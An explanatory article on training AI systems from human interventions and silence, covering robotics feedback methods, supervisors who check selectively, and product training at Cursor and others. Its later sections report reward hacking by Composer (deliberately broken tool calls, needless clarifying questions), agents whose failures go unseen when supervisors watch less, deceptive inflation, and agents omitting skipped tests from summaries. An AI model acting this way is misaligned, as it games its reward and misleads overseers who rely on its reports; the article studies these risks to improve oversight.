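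Warnell and colleagues used a cruder distribution, in which every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely. With it, 15 minutes of human feedback was enough to train a program to play an Atari bowling game better than people did. But ignoring the delay can remove the benefit of feedback. In a maze task in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), simply adding human feedback to the learner's ordinary reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but when it came late, the learner did no better than one without any human feedback.

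*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) notes that the assumed distribution of the supervisor's reaction times has to be roughly right. That distribution can change during a session. If each step lasts about 0.1 seconds and the supervisor becomes 1.3 seconds slower because she picks up her phone, the method will attribute her criticism to actions taken about 13 steps after the ones she objected to.

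TAMER's approach is also difficult to apply to takeovers. Its weights help the learner reconcile conflicting feedback, such as praise and criticism that both fall near the same action, but a takeover is always an objection. If all the feedback is negative, a learner that trains for long enough will predict an objection to every action that received even a small share of the blame. To clear the harmless actions, the learner needs some evidence in their favour. TAMER gets this evidence from praise and makes no update when the trainer is silent because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. A supervisor who only intervenes gives no praise, so the evidence has to come from her demonstrations or her silence.

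### Asking how late the takeover was

Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), the method in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, uses silence as evidence but gives it less weight when the supervisor was slow or lenient. For each takeover, the supervisor rates how bad things had become, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash, or a takeover too late to prevent one), and she can do this after the session. The paper assumes that people can judge in hindsight roughly how late they were, even if they can't give an exact number of seconds.

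LfDI then compares stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at level 3 and another passed without a takeover while the supervisor was reacting at level 1, the first was almost certainly worse. If a stretch led to a takeover at level 1 and another passed in silence while she was tolerating anything short of level 4, LfDI makes no comparison, since the silent stretch may have been just as bad. The learner fits a cost c to each action so that

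P(stretch A is worse than stretch B) = exp(C_A) / [exp(C_A) + exp(C_B)]

where C_A and C_B are the total costs of the actions in each stretch. An action that appears before many takeovers but seldom elsewhere gets a high cost. The harmless approach to the glass also appears in stretches that drew no objection, which keeps its cost down.

On the highway, LfDI reduced the share of runs that ended early to 34 percent, and the car travelled about 928 units. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's reports with the level they had asked her to aim for, 58 percent of runs ended early, so her reports mattered. The advantage was smaller at the roundabout, where LfDI completed 72 percent of runs and HG-DAgger 61 percent, and at the intersection, where both completed a little over half. The highway experiment also used more than 2,200 takeovers, which is a lot of work for a supervisor.

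### Correcting earlier or looking further ahead

Backtracking, a technique for simulated driving, rewrites the actions that led up to a takeover instead of marking them as bad. The system keeps the most recent steps in memory. When the supervisor takes over, it replaces the actions in those steps with a gradual transition from what the car was doing to what the supervisor does at the takeover.

For example, suppose the car makes four decisions a second and is steering straight ahead, at 0. One second later, the supervisor takes over and steers left at −0.8. A straight-line transition changes the three steps in between to −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The learner then trains on an earlier and gentler version of her correction, using data from both before and after the takeover.

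Researchers combined backtracking with a policy that predicts where the car should be 1.25 seconds later and then works out how to get there. A small delay affects a predicted position less than it affects a single steering command. In a simulated city with 80 other vehicles, each technique helped the car drive longer and farther without help, and the combination did best.

The rewritten actions make sense only if the right response was somewhere between the old action and the correction. This is often true of steering, but if the robot picked up the wrong glass, blending its movement with the supervisor's won't produce a movement that picks up the right one.

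*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that predicts where the learner is heading and shows likely failures to the supervisor, so that she can start reacting before they happen. When she takes over, the system assumes that she prefers her own action to the learner's, and it applies that preference to several predicted future situations as well. Cai and colleagues tested the method on driving and robot-arm tasks, using both human participants and trained policies as supervisors, and report that it needed about half as much data as comparable methods. The forecast gives the supervisor more time only for failures that the system can predict.

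### Faults without a takeover

Windows, shared blame, hindsight reports and backtracking all work backwards from an intervention. If the robot scrapes a plate for half a second and nobody takes over, these methods have nowhere to start. Lengthening the window hardly helps, because in the hour at the dishwasher, four-second windows before the two takeovers would cover 8 seconds of the 58 minutes of silence.

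A brief fault may still lose its approval if the learner does something similar for longer at another time and the supervisor stops it. Another source of information can also identify faults that the supervisor has no time to stop. Adding unsupervised runs to LfDI reduced the share of runs that ended early from 50 to 34 percent, because the simulator detected each crash and marked it as level 4. This would be harder in homes, since few have a sensor that detects damage such as scratched plates.

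Software agents make the problem worse because they can act faster than people can read. Suppose a coding agent writes 30 words a second without pausing and its supervisor reads four. She reaches what it wrote after 10 seconds with a delay of 65 seconds, and what it wrote after a minute with a delay of six and a half minutes. Her delay keeps growing as the agent works, so no fixed window or distribution of delays fits it. If training penalizes whatever the agent was doing just before she stopped it, the penalty may fall on a harmless test several files away from the fault.

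With text, unlike movement, a supervisor can point to the line she objects to, so nobody has to infer it from the timing of her objection. She can often undo the change too. But an agent can delete a file or send an email in a fraction of a second, and objecting afterwards won't unsend the email.

Pointing to a problem also works only if the supervisor has read that part. After five minutes, the agent has written 9,000 words and she has had time to read 1,200 of them. If she ends the session then without objecting, her silence is no evidence of whether she would approve of the other 7,800.

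## What goes wrong when supervisors check only some behaviour?

A supervisor who has time to read only 1,200 of an agent's 9,000 words must choose which ones to read and which of the problems she finds are worth stopping the agent for. She may say nothing about a file because she skipped it, or because she read it, disliked a clumsy function and let it pass. In the second case, she has an opinion that the learner never receives. A record of which files she opened would identify the skipped file, but it would make the clumsy function look approved.

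Users of coding agents say they choose what to read closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about the permission requests agents send them. About 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time.

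### Correcting a robot when it stops making progress

Many simulated supervisors in robotics research step in when the robot's current action is bad. *Q-OIL* tested whether human supervisors do the same. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The study recorded 24 runs and about 200,000 steps.

The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task, which let them estimate the value V of any situation. V is higher when the robot is fewer steps from success. They then compared two possible triggers for an intervention: how much worse the robot's current action was than the best one available, and how much progress the robot had made over the last k steps:

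progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

The relative value of the current action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. Progress differed more, because people tended to take over after a stretch in which V had levelled off or fallen. This was true for every participant and task.

A robot can stall without any single action looking bad. In an invented example, V falls by 1 percent for each extra step between the robot and its goal, and the robot is hovering 100 steps away. Each wasted movement leaves it one step farther from the goal than the best movement would, so the wasted movement is worth 99 percent as much. But after 30 wasted movements, the robot is still 100 steps away when it could have been 70 away, and V is 0.37 instead of 0.49.

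The researchers turned this finding into a simulated supervisor:

P(intervene) = α if progress < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the threshold below which progress counts as stalled, and α and β are intervention rates taken from the human data. They tested how well this rule and two others predicted interventions in data they had held back:

| Simulated supervisor | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it predicted |
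|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Judges the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Judges recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The results for the random rule imply that people intervened at about 8.4 percent of the moments in the test. That means they intervened at 17.5 percent of the moments the progress rule counted as stalled and about 4.6 percent of the others. Because they let more than four-fifths of the stalled moments pass without intervening, one silent moment lowers the odds of a stall by only about 14 percent.

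The progress rule did better at its main purpose, comparing learning algorithms without recruiting people each time. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, for 48 runs in all. Ranked by final success, the algorithms came out in the same order with the simulated supervisor as with the real ones, a rank correlation of 1.0. A random order would match about once in 720 tries. But this is one ranking from four people, and two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own.

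If people mostly intervene when a robot stalls, their silence may mean only that they think it is still making progress, not that they approve of its last action. A robot that pauses to check that a glass is stable appears to have stalled, so training that penalises takeovers could teach it to skip the check. The study couldn't test this because it measured value only by how soon the robot would finish the task, so scratching a plate without causing a delay wouldn't lower the score. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had described the job to them that way, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

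Takeovers weren't clear evidence of a fault either. About 30 percent of them left the robot further from its goal. Some participants also seem to have preferred a different way to reach the goal, such as grasping an object from the other side.

The researchers' learning algorithm, also called Q-OIL, allows for this. It adds a small bonus to the value of the person's actions during a takeover and keeps that bonus from spreading to the steps that prompted the takeover. Uncorrected actions get their value from a separate reward for completing the task. The algorithm therefore doesn't depend on what silence means, but it requires another way to determine whether the robot succeeded.

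### Holding a competent robot to a higher standard

A supervisor's standard can change with the robot's record. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm toward the right hole at any time. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of attempts for half the participants and 25 percent for the rest. Participants believed the arm was learning from them and they would earn more if it succeeded.

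People corrected the competent arm earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the competent arm took an efficient path, people stepped in after 13.5 seconds on average, with 14 percent of the path left. With the incompetent arm, they stepped in after 14.3 seconds, with 5 percent left. The pattern was similar when the competent arm exaggerated its movements to make its target obvious (legible motion). Wang and colleagues report no such pattern when the arm disguised its target by first moving toward other holes.

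People corrected the competent robot arm in 9.8 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0 percent for the incompetent arm. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. People might then stay silent about a small deviation early in training but correct the same deviation once the robot has improved.

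The paper reports that people missed 11.3 percent of the incompetent arm's failures and 2.8 percent of the competent arm's, but these figures don't fit its own counts. The incompetent arm was heading for failure in 1,440 attempts. If people had missed 11.3 percent of those, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, including unnecessary ones, but the paper lists 1,411. The numbers do fit if the labels of two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1 percent of the incompetent arm's failures and 7.1 percent of the competent arm's, and 11.3 and 2.8 percent would be the chances that an uncorrected attempt was a failure.

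On this reading, an uncorrected attempt by the incompetent arm was four times as likely to be a failure as one by the competent arm, because the incompetent arm failed so often. But silence was stronger evidence of success for the incompetent arm, reducing the odds of failure by a factor of about 24, compared with about 12 for the competent arm. The supervisors had nothing else to do and missed few failures, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over a long shift.

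An earlier experiment found that people's feedback on an action can depend on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. Workers tended to reward the first step of the last episode if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. The paper also reports that trainers in previous studies gave less feedback as training went on. This could be because they got tired, but it could also be because they were responding to improvement, in which case growing silence may mean that the learner has stopped improving.

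### Watching less after a clean record

A supervisor may also skip whole episodes. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, simulated a supervisor with limited attention. It oversees an AI agent that tends to ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. The simulated supervisor has a trust level t, which starts at 0.5, and it watches each episode with probability 1 − t. Trust then changes as follows:

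- if it watches an episode and finds no fault, t rises by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.95;
- if it watches an episode and finds a failure, t drops to 0;
- if it doesn't watch, t stays the same.

The supervisor starts by watching half of the episodes. After watching five episodes without seeing a failure, it watches only one in twenty. If the agent makes no mistakes, this takes about 23 episodes on average. If the supervisor sees even one failure, it always watches the next episode.

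Zavattari and colleagues score the agent by the burden it places on this supervisor:

burden = (episodes watched + 2 × interventions) / all episodes

A failure in an unwatched episode adds nothing, so the agent can get a good score either by behaving well or by failing when the supervisor isn't watching. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the rule leads to these long-run averages:

| Agent's failure rate | Failures per 1,000 episodes | Seen | Unseen |
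|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 424 | 76 |
| 20% | 200 | 53 | 147 |
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| 5% | 50 | 4 | 46 |

When the agent's failure rate falls from 50 to 20 percent, the number of unseen failures nearly doubles. The supervisor had been catching most failures only because their frequency kept its trust in the agent low.

Something similar happened when Zavattari and colleagues reduced the needless questions by adjusting the model's internal activity just before it asked one. Over three runs of 200 episodes, the supervisor saw 204 of 272 failures before the change and 11 of 57 afterwards. Failures fell by 79 percent and interventions by 95 percent. In one run the supervisor never intervened, although the agent failed 17 times.

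This watching rule was invented for a simulation, and nobody has fitted it to human behaviour. Zavattari and colleagues had people check the supervisor's verdicts on individual episodes, but not how its trust rose and fell. They also used the rule only for scoring, while a separate program that judged every episode produced the training labels.

Some AI systems do cut back their checking in this way. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had language models play a game in which a team escapes by giving a four-part password. Players can spend a coin to check part of the password, and a player who gives a wrong password dies. When one teammate was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60 to 85 percent fewer checks than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. GPT-5.1, for example, made 0.4 checks per game, compared with 2.8 without that memory.

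Claude Sonnet 4.6 resumed checking after failures, but how much depended on their timing. After two failures in a row, it aimed 57 percent of its checks at the unreliable teammate. After two failures far apart, it aimed only 24 percent there, the same as with no history. An AI supervisor like this might never look closely at a fault that appears only now and then.

### Missing judgements and missing outcomes

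Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the reasons data are missing. The main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which roughly means that the chance of a value being missing may depend on recorded information but not on the missing value itself. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that researchers have used the term inconsistently.

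Suppose older people are more likely to skip a survey question about income. If the survey records everyone's age, and skipping is unrelated to income among people of the same age, the analyst can estimate the average income for each age group and combine the estimates. But if people skip the question because they earn a lot, their answers are "missing not at random", and the average among those who answered will be too low, even in a huge survey.

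In supervision, the missing values are the supervisor's judgements of behaviour she didn't watch. The simulated supervisor with the trust level meets Rubin's condition if the log records which episodes it watched, because its decision to watch depends only on its earlier verdicts. If 10 percent of episodes are failures, it watches about 118 of 1,000 episodes and sees about 12 failures. Ignoring the missing judgements means dividing 12 by 118, which gives roughly the right rate. Treating silence as approval fills in every missing judgement as "fine", which means dividing 12 by 1,000 and getting 1.2 percent.

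The supervisor at the dishwasher is less likely to meet the condition. She may look up from her phone because she hears a clink, and if the log doesn't include sound, it won't show why she was watching. The moments she watches will contain more faults than usual, especially noisy ones, so even an accurate record of when she was watching would give a misleading fault rate.

Interventions leave a different gap, because once a supervisor takes the controls from a robot, nobody finds out whether it would have recovered by itself. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar gap in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

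D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. If an AI system rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, repayment records showed which was right. If the system approved someone the officer had rejected, no loan was made, so there was no repayment record to check.

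The problem is worse when the person deciding knows something that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes this point about judges. Suppose a supervisor lets a robot snatch jars from the edge of a counter only when they are plastic, but the robot's camera can't tell plastic from glass. Every completed snatch in the log ended harmlessly, so a robot that learns from those outcomes will snatch glass jars too.

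More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. D'Amour explains that such data can give only a range for how well an AI system would perform acting alone. The range widens with the share of cases where the system would go ahead but the person said no. For example, if in 8 percent of runs a new robot policy would do something the supervisor has always stopped, its failure rate is uncertain by up to 8 percentage points, however long the log is.

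### How the learner changes what gets seen

When the dishwasher robot tightened its grip, the overall detection rate fell because hidden scratches replaced visible spills. The rate can also fall when training does nothing but remove faults. Suppose the robot commits 100 faults a month at the front of the machine, where she catches 80 percent, and 100 at the back, where she catches 10 percent. Assume that each round of training removes the same share of faults as she catches:

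| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults at the front | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Faults at the back | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Interventions | 90 | 25 | 11 |
| Overall detection rate | 45% | 23% | 13% |

Interventions fall by 87 percent and faults by 57 percent. The remaining faults are mostly at the back, so further silence provides little information about them.

Coding agents could also drift toward faults that reviewers don't notice. In the survey of software practitioners, a quarter said they focus on the command or title when they review a request. If training rewards an agent for drawing no objections, harmful changes with familiar titles are more likely to survive than the same changes with alarming titles.

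*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for AI systems that learn from the preferences of people who see only part of their behaviour. If the policy that looks best to these people isn't actually the best, it must show at least one of two distortions compared with the best policy. In "deceptive inflation", people overestimate its behaviour more, which makes it look better to them. In "overjustification", it performs worse in order to stop people underestimating it.

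A dishwasher robot would show deceptive inflation if it pushed chipped plates to the back, and overjustification if it wasted time holding up each clean plate for inspection. The proof concerns people who compare behaviours, so it doesn't apply directly to a supervisor who only interrupts, though she too can object only to what she notices.

### The case for checking some things first

Selective checking can be a sensible use of limited time. Suppose an agent makes 50 deletions and 950 edits, and 4 percent of each are faulty. A faulty deletion does 100 units of harm and a faulty edit does 1. The supervisor has time to check 100 of these 1,000 actions. If she picks the 100 at random, she prevents about 24 units of harm on average. If she checks every deletion and 50 random edits, she prevents about 202.

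Chen also argues against checking as much as possible. The model that never learned to trust a reliable teammate came last in every scenario in which that teammate sometimes failed, and 99 percent of its deaths came from indecision. The game's rules make this result more likely, because they eliminate a player at random whenever nobody offers a password. Constant checking would do less harm in a job where delays matter little.

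The supervisor's priorities mislead the learner only if it has no record of them. In the example, she corrects two of the 50 deletions and two of the 950 edits. A learner that counts silence as approval will estimate that deletions are 19 times as likely to be faulty as edits. If it has a record of which 100 actions she checked, it will calculate a fault rate of two in 50 for both kinds and treat the other 900 edits as unjudged. This estimate is reliable for edits because she chose which ones to check at random. If she had picked the 50 that looked most suspicious, the learner would overestimate how many edits are faulty.

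It is hard to keep an accurate record of what a supervisor has checked. A log of her clicks wouldn't reliably show this, since some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described approving an AI system's actions while attending only to whether the final result worked. Asking her to mark what she has read would be more accurate, but it would use some of the time that selective checking saves.

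A record of what the supervisor checked is not enough to distinguish behaviour she approved of from behaviour she merely tolerated. The learner also needs information about which kinds of fault she meant to correct.

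## What have products learned from users who did not object?

Companies that train AI systems on their customers' behaviour seldom know which outputs a customer read or which faults the customer meant to correct. They still have to decide how to interpret a lack of response, and the answer depends on the product. In code completion, a suggestion usually counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't respond to it, whereas a coding agent's edit counts in the agent's favour if the programmer leaves it alone.

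The products differ in what happens if the user does nothing. A completion tool shows its suggestion as grey text, which disappears unless the user presses the Tab key. An agent writes its changes into the user's files, where they stay unless someone removes them. When the user does nothing, the company counts the completion as rejected and the agent's changes as accepted.

### Suggestions that users leave untouched

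RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open system for training a completion model on its users' reactions. The editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as not accepted if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who studies a suggestion for 11 seconds, answers the phone or types the same code by hand is therefore treated as having rejected it. The developers had too few real users to test this rule, so a language model scored the completions in their experiments.

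*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) describes how JetBrains, which makes code editors, trained models to decide when to offer a completion. Users accept about 31 percent of the completions they see. The company counted accepted completions as positive examples and the rest as negative, whether the user pressed Escape or just kept typing. Its "cancel rate", which is meant to capture annoyance, counts only actions such as pressing Escape, because these are more likely to indicate frustration. A suggestion that a user ignored by typing on is therefore a rejection in training but not a cancellation in evaluation.

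A proposed programming interface for Microsoft's VS Code editor has separate codes for accepted, rejected and ignored suggestions. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion requires an explicit action. For ignored suggestions, the interface also records whether what the user typed differed from the suggestion. This could distinguish a programmer who typed the suggested code by hand from one who wrote something else.

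Pressing Tab is ambiguous too. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) points out that developers may accept boilerplate, meaning routine code, and edit it later.

Counting silence as rejection labels some welcome suggestions as bad, which is the opposite of the error made by counting it as approval. This usually does less harm, since a missing suggestion breaks nothing, but it can make a tool less helpful even as its acceptance rate rises. In a JetBrains trial with about 3,500 users, a model that decided when to request completions raised the acceptance rate by 2.7 percent and cut cancellations by 4.5 percent, but the share of users' code that came from completions fell by 2.4 percent.

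### How Cursor trained its Tab model

The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained models on both readings of silence. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). The company's accounts of its training use the old name.

Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions because they distract people. One option was a separate filter. In 2022, GitHub's competing tool, Copilot, had a filter that calculated a score from 11 features of the situation and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15 percent. Cursor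 instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself.

Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues give this example of a suitable reward:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion;
- −0.25 if the user sees the suggestion and doesn't accept it;
- 0 if Tab shows nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

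0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero, the reward for showing nothing, only when p is more than 25 percent. The reward that Cursor actually uses also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

The company then adjusts the model by a policy-gradient method, which estimates how to change the model's internal settings to raise its average reward:

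direction of change = average of R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that Tab would take that action in that state. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in settings that would most increase this probability. Multiplying it by R makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. If users accept 30 of 100 similar suggestions, the rewards add up to 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = +5, and Tab will make such suggestions more often. If users accept only 20, the total is −5, and Tab will make them less often.

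The formula is valid only for actions that the current version of the model chose, which engineers call on-policy data. Cursor therefore has to release the new version after each update and collect new reactions. Jackson and colleagues report that each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions they would not have accepted.

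GitHub got similar results for Copilot's next edit suggestions without using silence as a reward. In its reinforcement learning, a large reasoning model graded each suggestion against written criteria. GitHub then compared candidate models by how often developers accepted or hid their suggestions. Its November release showed developers 24.5 percent fewer suggestions than the previous version and had a 26.5 percent higher acceptance rate. The products and starting points differ, but Cursor's figures alone don't show that Cursor needed to learn from silence.

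Tab's reward also discourages suggestions that people value but don't accept. Suppose programmers welcome half of all suggestions of a certain kind but accept only 40 percent of the welcome ones, because they prefer to read the idea and write it their own way. The acceptance rate is then 20 percent, and training suppresses these suggestions. Users then rarely see one they could accept, so the log contains little data that could correct the mistake.

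### Edits that stay in the code

Cursor measures its coding agent's Keep Rate, which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. A language model also reads the user's next message to judge whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent succeeded, while if the user pastes in an error report, it probably failed. They use both measures to compare versions of the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and information.

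An edit may stay because it works, because nobody read it, or because its defect hasn't caused trouble yet. Programmers often miss hidden defects even when they have time to look for them, and keeping defective code raises the Keep Rate as much as keeping good code. A user moving on to the next feature is similarly weak evidence that the code works, since people also move on from code they haven't tested.

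In 2026 Cursor began using such reactions to train Composer, the model that powers its agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that companies usually train coding models in simulated environments. A simulation can copy the computer closely, but the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. Training on real use avoids the need to do so.

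Each round of training has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version of Composer and turns the users' responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust the model and makes the changes.
3. It runs the new version through standard tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

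A round takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, and the company needs large batches of data to see progress.

The company has not published the full reward formula, but part of the reward comes from Composer's edits. It reported that in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, edits by Composer 1.5 persisted in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

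These gains are small and were reported without margins of error. If Cursor assigned versions at random, both groups of users were equally careful at the start, so a real difference would have to come from the models. But a version whose faults are harder to notice would also have more edits that persist and fewer complaints. The speed of training makes this harder to detect, because most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, and a defect that surfaces a week later would probably come too late to count against the version that wrote it.

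### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Both began with a gap in what the company recorded or scored.

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. A badly formed call fails, and Cursor originally discarded examples that contained one. Composer learned to make badly formed calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

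Suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1. If Composer has a 20 percent chance of success, a real attempt gets −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls aren't in the data, so training doesn't directly make them more or less likely, but they make up a larger share of Composer's output as real attempts decline.

The missing signal was the penalty for a task Composer didn't complete. Composer produced the discarded records mostly when the result would have been bad, so they weren't a random sample. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

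A different gap in the reward led Composer to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on edits, so Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, and there was no penalty for failing to make an edit that the user wanted. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate, although it hasn't said exactly how.

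Composer left the user nothing to undo, much as the simulated spacecraft avoided interventions by never landing. Its two failures, broken tool calls and unnecessary questions, could occur even when users were paying attention. Someone waiting for a bug fix would notice either one, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more ways to cheat in real use than in a simulation, but that cheating is harder to get away with because real users have work to finish. They compare each attempt to a bug report that helps the company improve its training. This is persuasive for faults that users or engineers can see, since broken calls and falling edit rates show up in ordinary usage statistics. But a subtle defect that users accept produces no such report, and it looks like success in every measure the company has described.

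### Chatbot users who don't reply

If a user does not respond to a chatbot's answer, the answer stays visible and the user's files do not change, so this outcome does not show whether the user approved. Someone who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained only on conversations in which the user replied to an answer. They started with about 20,000 real conversations and left out roughly 6,000 in which the user never sent a second message. The remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 answers with a follow-up.

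In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model says yes and then adds a sentence, so the user repeats the instruction. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The token's score is

log [P(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / P(token, given the conversation alone)]

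If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 40 percent to 5 percent, its score is about −2.1, and training makes the token less likely. If the follow-up raises the probability, the score is positive.

This training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general answer quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. A smaller version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that unrelated follow-ups had little effect in the examples they examined. A user who changes the subject therefore provides almost no evidence under their method, whereas Heule and Katz count moving on to another feature as a strong sign of success.

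Users' replies aren't always a good guide for training either. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from two large collections of chats and trained models on what users had said was wrong. This helped with short questions written by researchers but not with longer, more complex ones.

Other researchers have tried to learn from people who don't reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that records whether a user copied an answer. Users copy an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. People often copy factual answers into a document but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it.

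Let y be the probability that the user likes an answer, and t the probability that they would act on an answer of that kind. If they don't copy it, the probability that they liked it is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

When a user doesn't copy an answer that had an 80 percent chance of being liked, that chance falls to about 29 percent if the answer is factual and t is 0.9, but only to 78 percent if the answer is part of a casual chat and t is 0.1.

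The method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate y and another to estimate t. On three datasets, Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with a model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. The simpler model's predictions explained 12, 15 and 55 percent of the variation in people's actual preferences, and ImplicitRM's explained 31, 52 and 79 percent. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when people seldom acted on answers they liked.

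However, Wang and colleagues simulated silence in these experiments by taking datasets in which every answer had a rating and hiding some of the positive ratings. Real logs show only the product of y and t. If users copy 8 percent of answers of some kind, that could mean they like 80 percent and copy a tenth of those, or like 10 percent and copy most of them. The paper proves that its method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but nobody can confirm that from a log of copies.

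*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements, which people produce even when they write nothing. But its reward model needs these movements as input, so people have to read new answers in every round of training.

### Could training on approvals weaken checking?

Companies retrain products like Composer many times, and each version affects how people use the next one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop. A tired user approves an agent's plans after a quick look, and the company treats the approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make users less likely to check carefully, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable.

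Suppose an agent skips a test and can either mention this in its summary or leave it out. The user asks questions if the summary mentions it and approves quickly if it doesn't. Even if nobody at the company intends it, training on approvals then favours leaving it out, and the user gradually loses one of the cues that used to make them look more closely.

The evidence is good for some parts of the loop. The experiments on automation complacency support the claim that checking weakens. Weaker checking then leads to more approvals almost by definition, since nobody objects to a fault they haven't noticed. Cursor's account of Composer confirms that at least one company trains on users' reactions to an agent, though it describes edits and follow-up messages, not clicks on approval prompts.

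The evidence that training on approvals produces outputs that discourage checking is only indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots took users' side more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted the more agreeable models. They also cite findings that people mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. These findings suggest that approvals would reward such outputs, but they don't show that an agent trained on approvals has become harder to check. Composer's failures show that a model in a real product can learn to exploit gaps in its reward, but neither failure made users less careful.

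The loop, in which each round of training makes people check less than before, is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Testing it would require following users through successive versions of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue.

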